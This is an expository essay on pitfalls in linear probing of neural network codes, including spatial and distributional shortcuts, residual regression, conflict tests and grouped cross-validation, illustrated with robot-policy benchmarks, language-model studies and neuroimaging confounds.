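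Most studies of a divided code already contain a positive control, since the same type of probe succeeds on the target partition. This rules out mislabelled data, but it is an easy case because training has usually made the label as decodable as possible there. A harder control would add a small fixed vector for each task to the other partition, then shrink these vectors until the probe no longer detects them. A researcher could then report that the probe was at chance on the original code and how large a signal it would have detected. This result would apply only to signals of that form, so a researcher worried about the band-shaped code in BlueDot's puzzle would have to add an artificial signal of that kind too.

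The size of the test set limits a negative result as well. With 500 independent test examples and ten tasks, a probe that scores exactly 10% has a 95% interval of about 2.6 percentage points on either side. Narrowing this to one point on either side takes about 3,500 examples. Kang had a similar problem when comparing robots trained with and without the encoder. Over ten pairs of training runs, the encoder raised the success rate by 3.3 points on average, with an interval from −7.0 to +13.6. This doesn't show that the encoder is useless, and Kang doesn't claim that it is. For reconstruction in the original ACT code, he set a tolerance of 1% in advance, and every comparison on validation data fell within it. A study of localisation could likewise state beforehand how far above chance the other partition may score and still count as not carrying the task.

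### When the rest of the code has to reveal the label

Sometimes no training method could remove the label from the partition, because the information the partition is supposed to hold reveals the label. *Task Representations Sufficient for Control Cannot Hide the Robot Body* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, makes this argument about robots with different bodies. Engineers want a code that describes what a robot is doing without revealing which robot it is. But if the code can predict the robot's movement, and the movement differs between bodies, the code must reveal the body.

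The proof builds a probe out of two existing parts. Let g be a function that predicts the movement y from the code z with a mean squared error of at most ε, and let ψ be a classifier that names the body from the movement with accuracy a. Then ψ(g(z)) names the body from the code. It can do worse than a only where the error in g(z) carries the movement across one of ψ's boundaries. This happens only if the true movement lies within some distance t of a boundary, which has a probability of at most δ(t), or if the error exceeds t, which by Markov's inequality has a probability of at most ε/t². The best probe on the code is therefore at least as accurate as

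a − [δ(t) + ε/t²]

for whichever t makes the bracket smallest. The reasoning is elementary, and it doesn't matter how the encoder was trained.

The experiments support it less directly. For robots with four, six or eight legs, where chance was 33%, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) identified the body from velocity alone with 90% accuracy, while a linear probe reached only 37%. The learned codes showed the same contrast. One, trained against a heavily weighted adversary, scored 38% with a linear probe and 100% with the forest, so using only the linear probe would have given a false negative. However, codes from random, untrained encoders also scored 100% with the forest. Each body has its own sensors and encoder, so the codes differ from the start, and the high accuracies don't show that predicting the movement forced the leak. The probe constructed as in the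 proof reached 58%, which is above chance but far below the 91% that the corresponding classifier reached on the true velocities.

A coarser code did much better. When the preprint's method reduced the code to eight symbols, the forest's accuracy fell to 40%, while the code kept 89% of its information about the task. The bodies then shared symbols such as "moving forward at this speed", and the code no longer recorded the small differences in gait that had distinguished them.

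The same argument applies to task identity. If the other partition describes the scene accurately, and the task can be identified from the scene alone with accuracy a, then a probe on that partition can also come close to a by recovering the scene and inferring the task from it. Masking the instruction from the partition doesn't prevent this, because the information comes from the scene. If every task in a dataset has its own arrangement of objects, a is close to 100%, so no network could pass a strict localisation test, which requires the probe to be at chance, while keeping a usable description of the scene in that partition.

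## Spatial shortcuts: naming the task from where things are

When each task in the data has its own layout, the layout is a *shortcut*, a feature that correlates with the task label and lets a probe predict the task without using any representation of it. A puzzle's grid size or the position of a single object can also be a shortcut.

Take two equally frequent robot tasks, putting a bowl on a plate and putting it on a stove. In recordings of the first task the bowl sits on average 10 cm left of the table's centre, and in recordings of the second 10 cm right of it, with a normal spread of 5 cm in both. Suppose one coordinate of the other partition records the bowl's position u in centimetres, positive to the right, and the partition contains nothing about the instruction. A linear probe needs only that coordinate. The log-odds in favour of the stove are

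log [p(stove | u) / p(plate | u)] = [(u + 10)² − (u − 10)²] / (2 × 5²) = 0.8u

A bowl 10 cm to the right therefore gives odds of about 3,000 to one. The probe's answer depends only on the sign of u and is right 97.7% of the time.

That accuracy is correct for these recordings, and task identity is present in the weak sense that something in the partition predicts the label. But the same probe scores 2.3% when the two positions are swapped and 50% when they are drawn at random, so its accuracy does not show that the partition represents the instruction.

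This shortcut can hide an accuracy gap or create one. If the target partition holds the instruction and a probe on it reaches 100% accuracy, the gap is only 2.3 points, even though the other partition never received the instruction. If the target partition encodes the bowl's position and the other encodes only colours and lighting, the gap is about 48 points, even though neither contains the instruction.

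### What flattening and pooling keep

An image network's code is usually a feature map, a grid with one vector per image patch. A probe on the flattened map can weight a feature differently at each place, whereas a probe on the pooled map receives only the feature's average. Suppose the map has two patches and one feature, which is 1 where the bowl is and 0 elsewhere. The flattened map is (1, 0) when the bowl is on the left and (0, 1) when it is on the right, so a linear probe can separate the two cases perfectly. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so a probe on the pooled map performs at chance.

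Pooling removes much less information about position when the features themselves depend on position. If there are two patches, and the one with the bowl has the value −1 on the left or +1 on the right while the other has 0, the average is −0.5 when the bowl is on the left and 0.5 when it is on the right. A linear probe can then separate the tasks again.

Transformers normally get such features from position embeddings. Attention alone ignores the order of its tokens, so designers add to each token a vector that identifies its place, and later layers can combine this vector with what the patch shows. Convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image, can get position from padding, the zeros that designers put around the edges. For example, a filter that adds a cell to its two neighbours turns a row of seven ones, with zeros beyond both ends, into 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2. Applying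 it again gives 5, 8, 9, 9, 9, 8, 5, which shows whether a cell is first, second or further from an edge. Each further layer carries this information inwards, and a filter that weights a cell's two neighbours unequally can also distinguish left from right.

Probing a single patch has the same problem. If a researcher picks the patch that contains the bowl, that patch's position embedding may reveal where the bowl is, and therefore the task.

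Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GAWM*, use the same difference between local and pooled features to train a robot model that forecasts future images. They train the forecast to match the features of each patch because a single embedding of the whole image constrains only its overall content, while patch features also constrain where the objects and the gripper will be. They use this argument to justify their training target and don't compare probes on the two kinds of features.

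If a researcher flattens one partition and pools the other, a layout cue may survive in only one of them and produce a gap in probe accuracy. Probing both partitions in both formats is safer. If accuracy is much lower with pooling than with flattening, this suggests that the probe relied on position, though averaging also dilutes any signal that only a few patches carry.

### A probe that read the nearest colour

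Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, found such shortcuts in a pilot experiment. They drew diagrams of five coloured, lettered nodes joined by arrows, and trained linear probes on the image patches inside models that answer questions about pictures. One label was the colour of node A, out of eight colours. A probe was meant to identify node A and then read its colour, but on patches in certain regions, probes reached 100% accuracy by reading the patch's own colour, whichever node it showed. For other labels, some probes used a patch's shape or position.

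The design of their main experiment suggests how a probe can score perfectly without finding node A. The training diagrams have random layouts, so a patch that shows a node shows node A about one time in five, and the best simple guess for node A's colour is the patch's own colour. In each set of test diagrams, every node stays in one place, so some patches always show node A, and on those patches the guess is always right.

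To address this, Yoshida and colleagues added a *dummy class*, made up of an equal number of diagrams without a node A, and gave it an extra label meaning that the target is absent. A probe that only outputs the nearest colour gets all of these diagrams wrong, so training now favours a probe that detects whether node A is present. They report that this resolved the problem.

With the dummy class in place, the patches where a probe could read node A's colour in the main model lay around node A, and they moved when the researchers moved the node. The signal therefore isn't tied to a fixed region of the image. But a probe that simply reports the nearest colour would also do best around node A, so the evidence against that shortcut comes from the dummy class. Other information was much less local. Probes could read the number of nodes marked A from almost every patch, including blank background,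 and in LLaVA 1.5, another of the models, even node A's properties were easier to read from the background than from the node. A group of tokens that covers one part of a scene may therefore hold information about another part.

The dummy class would work less well for task identity. A researcher could add runs with an empty instruction and label them "no task", but a linear probe could still succeed by adding two cues, the layout and the presence of any instruction. To prevent this, the researcher would need runs in which the instruction conflicts with the task that usually goes with the layout.

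### Position in a chain of reasoning

Position in a sequence can be a shortcut, just as position in space can. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* examines the internal states of language models as they write out their reasoning. The researchers copied the state at each token of the reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. A linear probe then predicted this outcome from the state. Early states led to correct answers more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by estimating a state's position in the reasoning.

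They trained two control probes on altered labels. The *origin control* gives all states at one position the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by recovering the position. The *within-position control* shuffles the true labels among the states at each position. This keeps each position's success rate but removes the information about which questions succeeded there, so a probe can do no better than predict that rate. The scores below are AUCs averaged over 25 sets of questions, and guessing gives 0.5.

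| Model | True labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

Selectivity averages 0.221 and 0.197 against the origin control and 0.284 and 0.263 against the within-position control. The within-position control is more relevant because it shows how well a probe could score using only differences in success rate between positions. Selectivity against it is positive for all 50 probes. The origin control measures how well a probe can read position, whether or not position is useful. Selectivity against it is negative for one probe, which scored only 0.524 on the true labels. Neither control covers cues other than position. For example, states at the same position in different chains belong to different words, and a probe might use the word.

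The within-position control can also be applied to layouts. Suppose the bowl is on the left in 80% of the runs of one task and 20% of the runs of the other. A researcher shuffles the task labels among runs with the same layout and retrains the probe. A probe that relied on the layout scores 80% before and after, while a probe that relied on the instruction falls from 100% to 80%. But if each layout belongs to a single task, shuffling within a layout changes no labels. Selectivity is then zero whatever the partition contains, so the control can't distinguish layout from instruction.

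### When the scene names the robot's task

Robot benchmarks often have this problem. Feng and colleagues probed data from LIBERO, which groups simulated tasks into suites of ten. In the Spatial suite, the tasks differ in where the bowl is, and in the Object suite, they differ in which object the robot must move. All ten tasks in the Goal suite share one scene, so only the instruction specifies whether the bowl goes on the stove or the plate.

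Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, tested whether robot policies follow the instruction or the scene by swapping in a different task's instruction. In a scene where only the instruction identifies the task, a policy carried out the swapped instruction in 97% of trials. In scenes where the layout identifies the task, a policy with the same architecture never did. A single policy trained on both kinds of scene carried out the swapped instruction in 98% and 0% of trials, respectively, so the difference doesn't come from training separate policies. A policy from another family, π0.5, followed the swapped instruction in 28% of the same episodes and completed neither task in 42%. How much a policy relies on the layout therefore depends on its training.

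Translated instructions give a similar picture. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) compares success rates for English instructions with those for translations into nine other languages. These are the results for one of its two policies:

| Suite | English | Range over nine other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.6% | 49.2–64.0% |
| Object | 98.4% | 73.2–97.8% |
| Goal | 97.9% | 6.4–15.2% |

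The Goal results are close to the 10% a policy would reach by picking one of the ten tasks at random and completing it. In French, success is 15.2% on Goal but 97.6% on Object. The policy evidently can't use the French instruction to choose a task, so on Object it must get most of the information it needs from the scene. The Spatial results are harder to interpret because an unfamiliar sentence may also disrupt a policy that could have inferred the task from the layout.

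A test with blank instructions only partly supports this. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that OpenVLA-OFT, a widely used policy, did about as well on Object without an instruction as with one, and that only the suite of long tasks showed a significant drop. The lack of a significant drop on Goal is surprising because its tasks share a scene, so nothing obvious identifies the task once the instruction is removed. Perhaps the tasks' starting states differ slightly and the policy uses those differences. A probe trained to identify the task from the first image of each run would show whether such a cue exists.

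Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, explain why training gives a policy so little reason to use language on such data. Let a be the action, v the image and ℓ the instruction. The best possible loss without the instruction exceeds the best possible loss with it by

H(a|v) − H(a|v,ℓ) = H(ℓ|v) − H(ℓ|v,a) ≤ H(ℓ|v)

The equality holds because both sides are the information that the instruction and the action share once the image is known. The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. If a classifier can identify which of ten instructions goes with an image with 95% accuracy, Fano's inequality puts this uncertainty at 0.45 bits or less, so a policy without language can come within 0.45 bits of the best loss.

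Xu and colleagues assume that the uncertainty is small in most robot datasets, because each recording has many frames but one instruction, and recordings with different instructions rarely share similar frames. The result also shows only that a policy loses little by ignoring language, not that training leads it to do so. Xie and Alanwar found a case of the reverse, in which they added a visual tag identifying the task to every training frame and the policy never learned to use it. They attribute this to the language pathway already fitting the data. The tag would still be enough for a probe trained on those images to identify the task, so a probe can depend on a cue that the policy doesn't use.

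All this makes the 87.8% accuracy that Feng and colleagues found for tokens computed from images and the instruction weaker evidence. Their frames came from the Spatial suite, where the bowl's position is correlated with the task, so the images alone could have revealed the task. Holding out whole trajectories doesn't prevent this, because other trajectories of the same task have nearly the same layout.

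### A scene code that never receives the instruction

Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA Dots*, designed a robot model in which one part of the code can't receive the instruction. One network processes the camera images and feeds two pathways. The task pathway rescales and shifts the image features according to the instruction. The dynamics pathway doesn't use the instruction. The model uses this second pathway's output, along with the robot's joint positions and planned actions, to predict what the scene will look like shortly afterwards. Attention masks keep instruction-dependent tokens out of the prediction.

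To test the design, they changed the instruction and held everything else fixed. The task latents and the chosen actions changed, but the dynamics latents and the predictions didn't change at all. That invariance was certain in advance, because the dynamics latents and the predictions are computed without the instruction. It confirms that the masks work as intended, but it doesn't show what the dynamics latents learned.

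They also ran the robot twice in each of 60 scenes, telling it once to put the bowl on the stove and once to put it on the plate. The robot succeeded at both in 50 scenes. A version without the language-dependent rescaling succeeded at both in 56. In that version, the task latents don't change with the instruction, and language affects the actions through separate tokens. The experiment therefore shows that the policy can follow different instructions in the same scene, but not that it needs task latents that vary with the instruction.

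Two kinds of independence are easy to confuse here. Let X be everything the dynamics pathway receives, Z its latents and L the instruction. The masks guarantee that

I(Z;L|X) = 0

so for a given scene the latents reveal nothing further about the instruction. Localisation requires I(Z;L) = 0, which means that the latents reveal nothing about the instruction to someone who hasn't seen the scene. The masks allow I(Z;L) to be as large as I(X;L), and if each of ten equally frequent tasks has its own layout, that is the full 3.32 bits. Pan and colleagues note themselves that they separate the inputs to the two pathways and don't require the two representations to be statistically independent.

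The way the model computes its latents makes them likely to record the layout. Both pathways use a *spatial softmax*, which turns the strengths f of a feature at different places into weights that add up to one, and then averages the coordinates of those places:

w_ij = exp(f_ij) / Σ exp(f_kl), position = (Σ w_ij x_i, Σ w_ij y_j)

Average pooling keeps a feature's overall strength but loses its location. The spatial softmax does roughly the opposite. It outputs a position for each feature, and adding the same amount to the feature everywhere leaves that position unchanged. A small network then turns the positions into 192 numbers.

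Pan and colleagues didn't probe the dynamics latents for task identity. A probe might well come close to 100% accuracy on the Spatial suite. It should be at chance on the first frames of the Goal suite, provided the starting states don't differ between tasks. It could do better on later frames, because the arm is by then moving towards the stove or the plate, which the images and joint positions show.

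One of their pilot studies suggests that scenes supply some of this information. They took an earlier model that received a task number and ran it without the number on the Object and Goal suites. It succeeded in 584 of 2,000 episodes, or 29%. Choosing at random among a suite's ten tasks would give at most 10%. They don't report the two suites separately.

### Controls and their costs

The strongest control is to run the network on every scene with every instruction. For ten tasks and 50 scenes this gives 500 codes, and since each scene occurs once with each instruction, the scene alone can't predict the label. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) describes a similar set-up for testing behaviour, in which the instruction changes but the starting scene and the robot's state stay fixed. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) divides a robot's environment into its visual background, the objects in it and their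 initial arrangement. All three have to stay the same across instructions, because any of them could reveal the task.

Crossing scenes with instructions is easy in a simulator but laborious with a real robot. It also restricts the probe to the first frame, before the arm has moved. For a dynamics partition like the one in JEPA Dots, the outcome is known beforehand, so the test mainly helps catch mistakes in the data. Some combinations may make no sense, such as an instruction to move a bottle in a scene without one, and the network's code for them may not resemble its code in normal use.

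Randomising positions is less strict but allows more varied scenes. The researcher draws object positions from the same distribution for every task, then trains a new probe on the resulting scenes. The old probe may have relied on layout alone, so it could fail on these scenes even if the partition represents the instruction. Random positions add variation unrelated to the label, so the new probe needs more examples. The network may also have learned its tasks from fixed layouts and work poorly on others, in which case low accuracy could reflect a network that no longer recognises the task. Some tasks don't allow full randomisation. For "pick up the bowl next to the ramekin", the bowl has to stay next to the ramekin because the instruction specifies its position, though both can move together.

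If new recordings aren't possible, a researcher can hold out layouts, training the probe on some arrangements of each task and testing it on others, much as Yoshida and colleagues tested theirs on unseen arrangements. This prevents the probe from succeeding by memorising particular scenes. However, the method requires several layouts per task, which many datasets lack, and it doesn't remove regularities shared by all of a task's layouts. In the bowl example, every new layout of the stove task would still tend to have the bowl on the right.

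A *position-only baseline* needs no new recordings. The researcher trains one probe on the objects' coordinates, without using the network, and a second on those coordinates joined to the partition. The difference in loss measures what the partition adds beyond the layout. This is the conditional measure described earlier, with positions in place of the other partition. A simulator provides the coordinates, but for real images someone has to measure or annotate them. Any cue the coordinates omit, such as an object's colour, adds to the partition's measured contribution. The baseline also becomes uninformative when positions nearly determine the task. In the bowl example, positions leave at most 0.16 bits of the original one bit of uncertainty about the task, so even a partition that stores the whole instruction could add no more than that.

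## Distributional shortcuts: naming the task from format, source or statistics of the data

Task labels can also correlate with properties other than position. Researchers often take each task from a different dataset, and datasets differ in vocabulary, prompt format, length and difficulty. A probe can then predict the task from features that identify the dataset. Such a feature is a *distributional shortcut*, a statistical property of the examples that differs between tasks.

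Words are the most obvious cue in text. A navigation puzzle contains "left" and "forward", while a logic puzzle contains "true" and "and", so a partition that records the vocabulary also reveals the task. In images, colour can reveal the task if, say, one laboratory recorded all examples of a task on a blue table. The answers can be a cue too. If "yes" is correct for 80% of the questions in one task and 20% in another, a probe can identify the task with 80% accuracy from a partition that holds only the answer. Uneven task frequencies raise the probe's accuracy even without a cue, so the baseline is then the accuracy of always guessing the most common task.

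These cues usually carry over to held-out examples from the same datasets, so high selectivity doesn't rule them out. Neither does shuffling the labels to test whether the accuracy could be due to chance.

### Three kinds of reasoning from three datasets

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem on a common research design in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They asked whether a language model represents three kinds of reasoning differently: deduction, which applies rules to reach a necessary conclusion; induction, which generalises from cases; and abduction, which looks for the best explanation. They took 250 questions for each kind from a separate benchmark, using LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge (school science questions, unrelated to the ARC grid puzzles) for induction, and αNLI for abduction.

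They ran the questions through the 40-layer Qwen3-14B and trained a linear probe on its state at the last token of the prompt. Accuracy was near chance (33.3%) in the early layers, as expected when every prompt ends with the same words. Balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, reached 100% at layer 32. The three groups of states also formed separate clusters, with estimated dimensions of 20.6, 28.5 and 33.6.

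A second probe, trained to name the source dataset, also reached 100%, as expected, because the two probes use the same labels under different names. The number of answer options is one possible cue, since αNLI questions have two options and the others have four. Sahoo and colleagues report 33.3% accuracy for a classifier given only this number. That figure looks wrong, because the classifier could identify every αNLI question and guess between the other two datasets, which gives 66.7%. When they left out αNLI, the probe still separated the remaining datasets almost perfectly, so it must have used other cues.

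Difficulty may have been one such shortcut. The model answered 73.2% of the LogiQA questions and 93.6% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly, so a code that recorded only whether the model was about to answer correctly would be enough to distinguish the two datasets with 60% accuracy.

The main test was a *residual analysis*. For each question, Sahoo and colleagues recorded the source dataset, the number of options and the length of the model's response. They fitted a linear regression to predict the model's state h from these three features, then trained a new probe on the residual r = h − ĥ, the part of the state that the regression did not predict. Accuracy fell from 100% to about 33.5%.

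They also tested whether the separation between the clusters affects what the model does. They took the difference between the average states of two reasoning types and added it at layer 32 while the model retried questions it had got wrong. The model answered 40.0% correctly, compared with an average of 31.7% when they added random directions of the same size. The p-value is 0.286, which implies that five of the 20 random directions did at least as well, since (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286. The test used at most 15 questions, so the difference amounts to little more than one question. The result is too imprecise to show whether the direction has an effect.

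Finally, they compared the model's written reasoning with short descriptions of the three types and assigned each response to the most similar description. This matched the intended type 42.5% of the time, and they conclude that the model reasons similarly on all three datasets. But if they counted all 750 responses, 42.5% is more than five standard errors above chance. They acknowledge that their similarity measure may also miss subtle differences.

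### What the regression removes

Sahoo and colleagues conclude that format accounts for the whole separation. Their residual analysis can't establish this, because of how the labels and the sources line up. Suppose the state for a question is

h = a(source) + b(reasoning type) + e

where a is the contribution of the dataset's style, b is the contribution of the reasoning type, and e varies between questions. Every deductive question comes from LogiQA and every LogiQA question counts as deductive, so only the sum a + b is measurable. Regressing on the source subtracts that sum, apart from a small effect of the regression's penalty on large weights. All three classes then have the same average state, and a linear probe trained on cross-entropy can learn nothing from them, as with LEACE. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model had represented the reasoning type perfectly.

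The data therefore fit two readings. Either b is zero and the original probe detected only format, or the model represents both format and reasoning type and the regression removed both. The perfect overlap between label and source alone is enough to show that the original 100% is no evidence for a representation of reasoning type.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that including the source in the regression may remove real signal. They suggest regressing out only the number of options and the response length, but that would leave vocabulary in place, so accuracy above chance wouldn't favour the second reading. They also attribute the clusters' different shapes to format, which the regression doesn't test. Subtracting a dataset's average moves its cluster without changing its shape, and a small-network probe might still distinguish the clusters.

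Residual analysis, which probes what remains of the code after the format is regressed out, is informative only when the format doesn't always match the task. Suppose there are two tasks and two formats, each coded as +1 or −1, and the format matches the task in 80% of examples. The best linear prediction of the task t from the format f is then 0.6f. If a coordinate of the code holds the task, its residual t − 0.6f has magnitude 0.4 or 1.6 and always has the sign of t, so a probe still reaches 100% accuracy. If the coordinate holds only the format, the residual is zero and the probe is at chance. When the format matches the task in every example, the residual is zero in both cases.

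Response length is a further difficulty because the model writes its response after computing the state that the probe reads. If deduction leads the model to write longer answers, length is partly a result of the reasoning type, so removing its effect also removes some of what the probe was meant to detect.

### Difficulty and response time in brain imaging

Neuroscientists ran into the same problem with response times. *Confounds in Multivariate Pattern Analysis* (Todd, Nystrom and Cohen, 2013) examined studies that use brain activity to decode which of two rules a person is applying. If someone finds one rule harder, they respond more slowly and some brain regions are more active. A decoder can then identify the rule from the level of effort.

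Such differences can cancel out across people, as experimenters often expect, when the measure is the average difference in activity between two rules, which has a sign. If half the participants find rule A harder and half find rule B harder, the differences average to zero. Decoding accuracy has no sign, so it doesn't cancel in this way. The decoder may reach 60% for every participant by using effort, whichever rule that person finds harder, and the average is then still 60%. The same applies to averaging probe accuracy over several trained networks, since a different task may be harder for each network.

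In Todd and colleagues' data, accounting for response time reduced a classifier's ability to distinguish the two rules. In a 2014 reply, Woolgar, Golland and Bode accepted the general point about direction and compared two ways of removing the effect of response time, but removing it made a negligible difference to rule decoding in their data. Difficulty therefore does not explain all earlier decoding results, and researchers have to check for its effect in each study.

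The check is easier to interpret when decoding still works after the correction. If accuracy falls, the decoder may have been using difficulty as a shortcut. Alternatively, applying the rule may itself take time, in which case the correction removed part of the rule's own signal. In networks, response length, confidence and the number of computing steps are ambiguous in the same way.

Snoek, Miletić and Scholte showed in 2019 that regressing out a confound before splitting the data into training and test sets can push accuracy below chance. Suppose the regression makes a class's residuals average zero over the whole dataset. If they average +0.1 in the four fifths used for training, they must average −0.4 in the remaining fifth, so the probe learns a pattern that reverses in the test set. Fitting the regression on the training examples alone removed this bias in the study's simulations and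 brain data.

### Probing within one task

Probing for differences within a single task can avoid some of these cues. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, using text-only inputs to models that process both text and images.

In Chameleon-7B, a linear probe distinguished 250 navigation puzzles from 250 Boolean expressions with 100% accuracy at each of 32 layers. The researchers attributed this to vocabulary. In Qwen3-VL-8B, they projected each state onto a random direction, and probes on the resulting single number still identified the task with 82.5% accuracy on average. When the cue is this strong, a probe's accuracy doesn't show where the network represents anything more specific about the task.

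They then used only the navigation puzzles, which list movements and ask whether the walker ends up back at the start. A simulator replayed each list to find the true endpoint. One probe predicted whether the endpoint was ahead of or behind the start, and another predicted whether its distance from the start was above the median. The table gives the range over ten model configurations.

| Label | Examples | Probe accuracy | Always naming the commoner class |
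|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead or behind | 126 | 82.5–90.4% | 67% |
| Distance above the median | 250 | 66.4–83.2% | 50% |

Balanced accuracy on the first label was 79.5–88.5%, compared with 50% for guessing, so the uneven classes don't explain the result. Vocabulary differences between tasks can't explain it either, because there is only one task.

Within the task, a probe could still do well by using a rough word count as a shortcut, because a list that contains "backward" more often than "forward" is more likely to end behind the start. This is plausible because in eight of the ten configurations, the ahead-or-behind label was easiest to read at what Zhang and colleagues call the embedding layer. A true embedding of the last token can't depend on the earlier instructions, so either this layer already includes some attention or the last token itself carries some information about the label.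 Distance was easiest to read in late layers, which fits better with the model combining the instructions. A probe on word counts alone would help show whether the shortcut explains the result.

Within-task probing shows that a code holds information about the state of a puzzle, but it can't show that the code holds task identity, because the task never varies. The equivalent test for task identity uses a set of tasks with the same vocabulary and format, like the copy-first and copy-last tasks of Bruijns and colleagues.

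### Making the shortcut less reliable

A *conflict test* pairs each example with a cue that belongs to a different class, so a probe that relies on the cue gives the wrong answer. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used such a test to measure how a probe's reliance on a cue changes with the cue's reliability.

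They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and laid one of ten textures over each photograph. The texture matched the photograph's class with probability p, and otherwise belonged to one of the other nine classes. For K equally frequent classes, the texture then carries

I = log₂ K + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ [(1 − p)/(K − 1)]

bits about the class. With ten classes, this is zero at p = 0.1 and 3.32 bits at p = 1. They computed codes for the images with six pretrained encoders, whose weights they kept fixed, and used the raw pixels as a seventh code. For each value of p they trained a separate probe to name the photograph's class. The table gives averages over the seven codes, with the bits calculated from the formula.

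| p | Bits in the texture | Accuracy, same p as in training | Accuracy in conflict | Names the texture's class in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 57.9% | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 72.0% | 55.2% | 9.9% |
| 0.50 | 0.74 | 84.0% | 50.8% | 18.3% |
| 0.75 | 1.72 | 91.3% | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| 1.00 | 3.32 | 100% | 11.4% | 85.5% |

As the texture becomes more reliable, ordinary held-out accuracy rises while conflict accuracy falls from 56.9% to 11.4%. Most of the fall comes in the last step. When the texture is wrong for a quarter of the training images, conflict accuracy is only 12 points lower than with an uninformative texture. Even a modest share of examples that break a shortcut can keep a probe from relying entirely on it.

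Accuracy on ordinary test images can fail to show a difference between probes. With a ViT-B/16 encoder, a probe trained at p = 0.5 reached 89.4% on these images, and one trained on degraded images with a perfectly reliable texture reached 89.1%. When the cues conflicted, they scored 72.5% and 3.7%.

The encoders were the same in every row of the table, so the fall in conflict accuracy doesn't mean that their codes lack the photograph's class. The probe trained at p = 1 could fit its training labels without using the class. As with randomised layouts, finding out what else the code contains takes a new probe. Conflict accuracy at p = 1 was higher with fainter textures (28.2%) than with stronger ones (7.8%). These textures were artificial and applied to photographs, so the percentages don't carry over to prompt formats or robot tasks.

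### Baselines built from the input

A researcher who can't change the data can estimate how well shortcuts alone could identify the task by training a classifier on simple features of the input. For text, these might be word counts, prompt length and number of options. For grid puzzles, they might be colours, grid sizes and the number of cells that change, which are some of the aspects of appearance that Liu and Shang had to keep from revealing the rule in RoSeViT.

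In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built a baseline of this kind for 1,600 grid puzzles. They labelled each puzzle by its action, such as recolouring or moving an object, and recorded a language model's state after it had read three solved examples. They then measured how often a puzzle's state was closer to that of another puzzle with the same action than to that of one with a different action, which didn't require training a probe. The model Qwen3.5-27B reached 73.4% at its best layer, compared with 50% by chance.

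Puzzles with the same action may simply look alike, so the comparisons were restricted. The two candidates for closest puzzle had to have the same kind of layout and be among the most similar quarter of pairs in grid size, colours and number of changed cells. The frequency of each action was also balanced. The model's score fell only to 71.6%. A list of 132 visual features, compared in the same way on the same pairs, scored 59.96%.

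The difference of almost 12 points is good evidence that the model's states reflect more than these features. But the features still scored ten points above chance after the matching, so it hadn't removed every visual cue. A better choice of features, or a classifier trained to weight them, might score higher, so the features' score is a minimum for what appearance alone can do.

Matching on appearance can also remove part of the task. Recolouring an object and moving it change different numbers of cells, so puzzles with equal numbers of changed cells are a biased sample of both actions. Removing response length causes the same problem, although here the score held up after matching. For a divided code, a researcher can combine the input features with each partition and measure what the partition adds, as with the position-only baseline.

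### Shared questions and faulty labels

*Split leakage*, the presence of closely related examples in both the training and test sets, can also raise a probe's score. If each question produces 15 examples and a random split assigns every example to one of five folds, the chance that a test example has no relatives in the training folds is (1/5)¹⁴, or practically zero. *Grouped cross-validation* keeps all examples from one question in the same fold, as Feng and colleagues did with robot trajectories.

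*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) measured how much this mattered in its data. Jia and Mu inserted an error into a language model's written reasoning and let the model continue. The model ignored the error, corrected it or followed it to a wrong answer, and probes predicted which outcome would follow from the model's states near the error. Grouping by question changed accuracy by less than two points.

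This is less reassuring for task identity. The model can ignore one error and follow another in the same question, so recognising the question only partly helps. But all frames of a robot trajectory have the same task label, so recognising the trajectory always gives the answer, and a random split could inflate accuracy far more.

A fault in the labels affected accuracy much more than the split did. Jia and Mu first labeled corrections by keywords such as "wait" and "actually", but some of the errors they inserted contained those words. The labels therefore depended partly on the kind of error inserted, which a probe could decode from the states. Accuracy fell from 99.9% to 75.0% when they replaced the labels with a language model's judgments and kept the states the same. Grouping by question couldn't have exposed the fault, because the same kinds of error occurred in every fold.

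Grouping by question also fails to remove cues to the dataset. The model ignored 94.5% of the errors in simple arithmetic problems, but only 41.5% and 37.4% in the two other benchmarks. Based on these rates and the overall totals, a classifier given only the dataset could predict whether the model ignored the error with about 64% accuracy, compared with 55% for always giving the more common answer. Holding out whole datasets would test for this cue, but this is impossible when each task comes from a single dataset, as it did for Sahoo and colleagues.

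### False gaps and hidden gaps

A distributional shortcut can create an accuracy gap between partitions or hide one. Suppose there are ten equally frequent tasks and ten prompt templates. Each task appears with its own template in 92% of examples and with one of the other nine, chosen at random, in the rest.

If the target partition stores the template, and neither partition stores the task in any other form, probes reach 92% on the target partition and 10% on the other. This 82-point gap shows only where the network stores the template. By Park and colleagues' formula, the template carries 2.67 bits about the task. That equals the minimum that Fano's inequality guarantees for a probe with 92% accuracy, so a shortcut can supply all the information that this accuracy implies.

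Now suppose both partitions store the template, but only the target partition also stores the task itself. The probes reach 100% on the target partition and 92% on the other, a gap of only eight points.

Assigning the templates at random and retraining the probes distinguishes the two codes. In the first code, both probes fall to 10% accuracy and the gap between them disappears. In the second, the probe on the target partition stays at 100% while the other falls to 10%, so the gap grows to 90 points.

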